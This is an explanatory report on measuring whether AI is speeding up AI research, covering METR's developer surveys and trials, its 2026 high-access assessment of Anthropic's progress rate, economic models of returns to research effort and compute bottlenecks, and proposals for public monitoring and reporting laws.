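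People can also report their speed accurately and still overstate the value of their work. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (*METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier*, 2026). Value rises less than speed partly because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who would once have made one chart may now make ten in the same time, but the other nine may add little. ClawdBytes (2026) reports that METR recommends also asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they may have a better view of what the organisation produces.

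OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are as good as ten without them, the uplift is about 1.7. The computing answer implies about 1.4 if output rises in proportion to compute. Both fall within METR's range for value and well below Anthropic's fourfold estimate. The answers are still opinions, but asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder about what AI is worth.

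Randomised trials don't rely on opinions, but they have become difficult to run. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the results unreliable, for reasons they give in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost the people whom AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

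The latest follow-up, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusal problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not inflate the result by taking on extra work of little value.

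The pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either adds to a person working alone. It also covers only one task, with an easily measured result, and AI tends to do best on tasks of that kind. The 1.8-fold gain therefore doesn't mean AI research as a whole became 1.8 times as fast in four months. But a company could repeat the test with each new model, and add tasks that require more judgement, without relying on staff to estimate their own productivity.

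## METR's 2026 assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic

Most measurements of AI research automation come from the companies doing the automating, and outsiders can rarely check them. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its records so METR could judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the argument.

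### Eleven weeks of access

METR (2025) announced that it wanted to assess the risks from each AI company as a whole, instead of from one model at a time. Its work at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data.

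Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the computing power used for training in many areas of work
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained and ran its models
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- how much code staff produced and how much they spent on AI agents
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them.

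Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews. Two Anthropic researchers collected and analysed much of the material. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration, but this arrangement meant it relied on Anthropic staff to help interpret the data.

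Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety research, so the assessment can't show whether safety work was keeping up with capabilities work. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

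### Dividing one slope by another

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, then divided the later rate by the earlier one. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 after it, for example, the result would be 1.9.

The actual result was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025, according to METR's report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

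Dividing one slope by the other cancels the index's arbitrary units, but the ratio still depends on how the index spaces out easy and hard tasks. If the index put more distance between scores at the top, only the later slope would get steeper. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about this assumption.

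| Estimate | Times the earlier rate | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
| Main index analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | The same index with different assumptions |
| All developers | 1.4 | Models from Anthropic and other companies |

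The bottom of the 1.1 to 2.9 range would mean almost no acceleration, but Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast says that almost every version of the analysis came out at around twice the old rate (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

The result of 1.4 for all developers is harder to dismiss. If the recent slope is the same in both comparisons, the whole group must have been improving about a third faster than Anthropic before October 2025. METR suggests two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Rodriguez describes this slightly differently, as Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would mean that their earlier progress was overstated and 1.4 is too low.

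The difference between these explanations matters because a company that is catching up can double its own pace without speeding up progress at the frontier. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli came away convinced.

### What the unreleased models add

On Epoch's index, which covers mostly public models, progress in 2026 stayed close to its earlier trend. METR could also see three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models.

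These later models help to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose the index had been rising by 1 point a month until October 2025. With a single jump, it keeps rising at that rate but gains an extra 5 points when an unusually large model arrives six months later. With a lasting acceleration, it rises by 1.9 points a month from October onward. After six months the gains are 11 and 11.4 points, too close to tell apart, but after twelve months they are 17 and 22.8.

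The jump scenario was plausible when only public models were visible. Anthropic's Mythos was a clear step up, but progress before and after it could have continued at the old pace. The system card, a technical document published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

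Toby Ord still prefers to explain the acceleration partly by a one-off jump. He argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings such a jump, and that allowing for this reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility about Mythos Preview, and suggested that Anthropic's focus on its internal benchmarks might also inflate the model's scores.

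With the newer models' scores, METR now considers a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. But the data covers only three models over a few months, and the newest scores are less certain because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### Ruling out faster growth in computing power

Anthropic was using much more computing power than before, but that alone cannot explain an acceleration. If every fourfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the index, a company that quadruples its compute every year will have a constant slope. To double compute's contribution to the slope, the company would have to increase its compute sixteenfold a year.

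METR had Anthropic's records of training compute, and its full analysis estimated how much compute, data and better algorithms had each contributed to the acceleration. METR was confident that compute had not started growing faster, according to posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is probably METR's firmest conclusion about the cause, because a company can measure its computing power far more reliably than the value of its researchers' ideas.

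The finding does not fully answer Ord's argument. A company's compute could grow at a steady average rate over several years while the compute used to train its models rose in large steps, if the company saved most of the increase for one big training run. A large step shortly after October 2025 would make the later slope look steeper for a while. Further models on the same steep trend would count against this explanation.

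### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. The simplest way to interpret this is to apply the percentage to the extra progress. At 1.9 times the old rate, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. The answer changes considerably with the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it:

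| Total acceleration | If AI caused 50% of the extra | If AI caused 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.32 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

The calculation also combines figures for different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% is for October 2026, and METR thinks AI's contribution grew over that year. AI's average effect over the year may therefore have been less than 1.7 times.

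Some of the public evidence for a large AI contribution comes from METR's interviews with researchers, who said AI let them try many more ideas. One said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. METR's finding also fits the sharp rise in Anthropic's own measure of how much of its research Claude leads.

Rodriguez adds that the speed-up began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the starting date is weak evidence. The continued acceleration is stronger evidence. Rodriguez argues that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not have sustained it for so long. The argument is more convincing for a single breakthrough than for hiring, since a company can keep hiring. One researcher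 said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done over the same year without AI. The 80% estimate is best understood as the opinion of people who saw a lot of relevant data and might reasonably have chosen 50% or 90%.

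### Why METR discounted the staff polls

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is different from the company's rate of progress. If half of a project's time goes on tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for training runs, the whole project speeds up by only about 1.8 times. A twelvefold gain on individual tasks could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate for the company, although that doesn't make the twelvefold figure accurate.

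METR already distrusted such surveys. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a more precise way to state such claims. A fourfold gain means that Anthropic would willingly give up all AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely for Mythos Preview. By the same standard, the October answers imply that staff would have to do twelve hours of work in every hour for Anthropic to accept the trade.

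### Would anything slow progress in the next year?

METR had not expected a large acceleration. It explains in its summary, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that research usually brings diminishing returns and that AI progress depends heavily on growing compute. A clear speed-up would therefore probably require much more of some other input. After seeing the internal data, most of the team came to believe that such a speed-up had happened, though some disagreed.

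METR then looked for anything that might stop progress over the following twelve months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic improvements, training compute, experiment compute or data. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The finding means only that METR did not find an obstacle to continued acceleration in the records Anthropic showed it, which is weaker than a forecast that acceleration will continue. Human judgement may also be a limit. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life." As long as people have to choose the main research directions and check the results, faster coding will bring diminishing gains. If AI takes over this work, that limit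 would weaken. METR therefore sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

### What readers must take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the main things METR saw but could not describe were key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also doesn't break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by stage of training.

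Readers can examine the index results and see how much they vary with METR's assumptions, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80% estimate, the finding on bottlenecks, and how the evidence fits together. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

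His argument is reasonable for specific training methods but less convincing for broad figures, such as a range for AI's contribution at each stage of training, because rivals would learn less from them about how to copy the gains.

### Too little evidence, or too much caution?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, considers the evidence insufficient. He objects that METR does not name the tests used for the index, and that such tests have answers a computer can check. Developers train models on this kind of problem, so higher scores do not necessarily mean the models are improving at the other abilities research requires. He cites AI agents' poor results on open-ended research in the Princeton-led experiment.

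Salvaggio also points to METR's close ties to the industry and to the report's timing, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He says Anthropic commissioned the report. Anthropic did invite METR, but did not pay it. His concern about incentives is still fair, because a finding of rapid progress could help a company that is about to sell shares.

His objection to the tests is a strong reason not to apply the result to all intellectual work, and METR makes the same qualification. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI is speeding up Anthropic, because much of AI research is programming, where models have improved most. The tests could also understate progress. METR notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

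Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that METR's result surprised so many people, since the AI companies had been describing a similar acceleration for months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and considers the report a big reason to expect superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

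Shlegeris also points out in reply to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. Rodriguez says the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason to give METR's judgement some weight beyond the published numbers, but it can't settle the disagreement, because neither Ord nor Shlegeris's readers can examine that evidence.

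A doubling in the rate of progress also isn't enough to support a forecast of superintelligence within a year or two. Such forecasts assume that the rate will keep rising, but it could instead stay at twice the old rate. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased again recently, but one comparison between two periods can't establish that the rate keeps rising.

### Auditing with high access

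Access to Anthropic's internal records let METR include models that the public could not test and compare the growth of capabilities with the growth of compute. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration. When METR reviewed the February report with less information, it agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

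Even so, METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. Anthropic chose what to show, could drop a question it had agreed to, and decided what the public could read. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This may lead an auditor to hold back criticism, even if no one asks it to.

METR's method is also slow compared with the progress it measures. Anthropic appears to have finished training two new models while METR was there. One assessment can give a good estimate of the current rate of progress, but to detect further acceleration, METR would need to repeat the same measurements, preferably with fixed definitions and a right to publish certain results every time.

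Anthropic has since gone further than its August statements. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met its own threshold for a doubling of progress, based on what it expected from future models. Readers cannot check those forecasts either. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates.

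Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. McCandlish's reasons for the redactions apply mainly to publication, since a government body could study the evidence confidentially without giving rivals a guide to faster research.

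## Whether the speed-up can sustain itself: the returns to research effort

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't show that the speed-up can sustain itself. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI would have to make the next one come sooner. To judge whether this would happen, researchers use a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*, which compares how much extra effort speeds up progress with how fast progress gets harder.

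### Deriving the condition

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, such as how much work a model does with a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Economists usually expect it to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, software that is twice as good improves 24% more slowly for the same effort.

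While people do all the research, better software doesn't add to *L*, so growth slows unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does all of it, a company can use more efficient software to run more AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling *S* also doubles *L*, the formula becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if *r* = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if *r* is exactly 1, and fades if *r* is below 1.

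Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and each doubling therefore takes about 87% as long as the one before. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so two cases with the same *r* can behave very differently. The table uses Chan and colleagues' assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months.

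| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Total improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 115% | Never | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | Never | – |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 76% | 17 months | About 300-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | About 370-fold |

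The last row shows the 17-month scenario that Chan and colleagues calculated. By the end, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The total improvement matters because software can't keep improving forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, efficiency could rise by a factor between a million (10^6) and 10^16 before reaching its limits. At the low end of that range, the 100,000-fold improvement in the third row would leave room for only another tenfold gain.

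Full automation could also bring a large one-off jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Such a jump would speed up research immediately, but *r* would determine whether research then kept accelerating.

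### Estimates from papers and company budgets

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved.

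The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields both include values below 1, and the wider of the two runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting a field's papers misses relevant work from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

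The average λ of 1.40 is a more serious problem for the 17-month figure. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents, *r*, is more reliable than either exponent alone. But even if *r* stays at 1.39, reaching ten times today's pace takes about three years if λ is 0.6.

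Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without using papers. If software improves at a steady rate, the benefit of extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, and *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimated that each year efficiency roughly tripled, while OpenAI's computing budget grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. With these two inputs weighted by their shares of spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so *r* is just under 1. This estimate leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise *r*.

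Both methods also apply the model far outside the conditions economists built it for, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Full automation could multiply effort by thousands almost at once. With unlimited researchers, the formula gives unlimited progress immediately, even though some discoveries have to come in sequence and experiments take time. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that limits how much research can usefully happen at the same time, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

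The model also counts researchers without accounting for their ability. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because it describes more AI workers, not more intelligent ones. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also improve its intelligence. This could raise *r* considerably if one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones cannot. But intelligence may improve more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

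### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen with roughly the chips that already exist. In one common formula, research effort is proportional to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is the number of researchers. If *K* stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 26%.

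Under this formula, *r* would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill apply the equivalent test of dividing their estimates by three and comparing the results with 1, which turns the range of 1.2 to 1.9 into 0.4 to 0.6. Only the very top of the interval for language models would still exceed 1.

The formula assumes that extra researchers always help a little, however few experiments they can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power by fitting two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the model where the scale of the largest training runs doesn't matter, researchers can substitute for computing power. In the model where experiments have to grow along with those runs, each input is of little use without the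 other, and a software-driven explosion appears impossible.

Nobody knows which assumption is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because they reduce the compute that experiments need but also make the largest training runs more productive, which raises the scale that experiments have to match.

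Even a strict limit on compute could allow a large temporary speed-up, though not a singularity. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress at most about 30 times as fast. The exact limit is 32 if labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, but it falls to about 8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight.

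### Data, stubborn tasks and slow training

Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have responded with reinforcement learning, which suits AI research but works less well in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive. Ho and Whitfill think an intelligence explosion would be less likely if most past software progress came from better data, although AI could help produce that data.

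**Tasks that resist automation.** AI might accelerate only the parts of research that are easy to check. Suppose two parts of training each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that part 10 times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain to just under 2 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt." It could look self-sustaining for a while and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other part.

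The smooth formula assumes each improvement is available immediately, but the largest training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, the third doubling takes 2.6 months. Once progress is ten times as fast, software efficiency doubles every two weeks and would rise about a hundredfold during a three-month run. The 17-month calculation therefore holds only if companies shorten their runs or can keep improving models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but don't know how far either can go.

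Ord's point about generation times therefore applies here. He uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the example where Chan and colleagues' *r* is 1.5. Each *r* exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. In the smooth formula, software quality then reaches infinity at a fixed date, about 35 months after full automation in that example. A minimum generation time rules this out, however large *r* is.

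An AI could redesign the software around itself in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects the shortest of these loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

### Can the loop sustain itself before full automation?

The estimates so far describe what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the period in which people still do part of it. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. METR supported the project and employs Cunningham. Whitfill is also a co-author, so this paper is not fully independent of the estimates above.

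Their condition is based on a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output that follows from a 1% change in its input. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of these elasticities is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. The loop then sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

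They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey about Mythos Preview, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. This is well short of 15%, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's survey gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times as much value, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

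However, 9% is an average over the whole period. If the first 8 points raised productivity by only 20% and the next 8 raised it to four times its original level, each recent point would have added about 15%. The loop would then have reached the threshold, even though the average is below it. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably rising.

The threshold also depends on how fast software is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes with the rate if research effort still grows threefold a year and everything else stays the same.

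| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6.3 times (doubling every 4.5 months) | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Anthropic's fourfold estimate would put the loop almost at the threshold in the second row and above it in the third. METR's survey figures would leave it below the threshold in all three rows. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

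Another way to estimate the effect is to look at spending. Older research suggests that one index point is equivalent to having about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend their money where it helps most, the gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by AI's share of the research budget. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30%, and essentially all of it if the figure is 15%.

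Even a loop that passed this test might not transform other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, especially in work that a computer can check. They also describe a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue and companies spend it on chips and data. The spending would ease the limit on computing power, and the loop could help one company long before it had the economy-wide effects in Nordhaus's model.

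### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and expects it to become superhuman in areas where answers are easy to check, but he doubts this will lead to runaway improvement. On tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research tasks but completed none of them fully autonomously.

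If METR's survey figures are right, Cunningham and colleagues' condition is also not yet met, because each index point would need to have about 3.5 to 7 times the effect those figures imply. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

Full automation could still close this gap of 3.5 to 7 times quickly. If people no longer limited the research, a 1% improvement in software could raise effort by a full 1%, instead of the 0.14% to 0.28% that METR's survey figures imply. That change alone would close the gap if *r* were at least 1.

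Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks diminishing returns would still prevent a runaway unless there was a major conceptual breakthrough. The unreliability of today's agents, which he documents, is good evidence that full automation hasn't arrived, but we can infer little from it about how progress would behave afterwards. He is right about diminishing returns preventing a runaway only if *r* is below 1, and the existing estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is.

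### The data that would settle r

AI companies have most of the data that researchers need to estimate *r* properly.

| Data needed | Why it matters | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Measures the output of research | Estimates from 3 to 10 times a year, with little data on training compute since 2024 |
| Research spending on staff and experiments | Shows how fast total effort is growing | Partial figures, such as OpenAI's 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute |
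| Research spending on running AI | Shows how much of the effort comes from AI | Scattered company figures but no totals |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | Tests whether capable models actually improve research | Mostly companies' own accounts |

Better records would not fully solve the problem, because computing power, staff and software have all grown together. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much progress they make. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough computing power to run these experiments at the largest scale.

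As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone would add 10% but doubling both would add 100%, a shortage of compute would probably stop a software-driven explosion early. If doubling researchers alone would add 80%, compute would be a much weaker constraint. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who make these trade-offs at work.

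Researchers would also need to re-measure *r* regularly, since it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. METR saw many of the inputs for such an estimate at Anthropic, but most are missing from its public report, so outside researchers can't use them to calculate *r*.

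## Public monitoring bodies and reporting laws

AI companies hold most of the data that could show whether AI is speeding up its own development, so a public monitor's value depends largely on what it is allowed to see. Its value also depends on whether it repeats the same measurements over time and whether its findings reach someone who can act on them. Universities and governments first tracked AI with public data and only recently turned to companies' internal records.

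### Monitoring with public data

Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* describes the 2017 launch of the AI Index, an attempt to measure AI the way GDP measures the economy. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived it, said that people discussing AI were "flying blind." The index combined at least 18 measures, such as papers published, job openings and investment in startups, with comparisons between AI and people in areas such as speech recognition.

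The first edition found that image and speech recognition were close to human performance or beyond it. Shoham added that computers still lacked the general intelligence of a five-year-old. Many of the other measures tracked interest in AI more than its abilities, such as enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine-learning course, which had grown 45-fold in 30 years. The people who compile the Index publish their findings and have no right to see company records. Its early funders included Google and Microsoft.

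*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that governments should measure and monitor AI development themselves. Clark had served on the AI Index's steering committee while at OpenAI and was at Anthropic by 2021. The paper defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating measurements to reveal changes. In 2018, the Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis systems once and found that they worked less well for some groups of people. In 2019, the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such occasional audits continuous.

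They also suggested watching the inputs to AI research, such as computing power, data and funding, because these may change before test scores do. They wanted governments to compare trends as well. For example, if AI for cyberattacks were improving faster than AI for defence, officials could pay for more defensive research.

Whittlestone and Clark preferred government staff to outside contractors for the core monitoring work, so that the results would fit policy needs and officials would gain technical skills. They predicted that without public monitoring, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests, and lawmakers caught by surprise would write hurried, imprecise laws.

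However, according to a footnote in their proposal, governments would examine only what any ordinary customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to corporate information. That limit was reasonable when the main worry was harm from products already on sale, but a government that kept to it today would miss systems that companies use for their own research before releasing them. Clark has since co-written a 2026 paper with Chan and colleagues in which they ask policymakers to consider mandatory reports on internal research and outside auditors stationed inside companies.

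*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting of companies' AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and legal protection for employees who raise concerns. It argues that governments need this information before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. It also recommends that governments track progress in other countries.

### RAND's early-warning system

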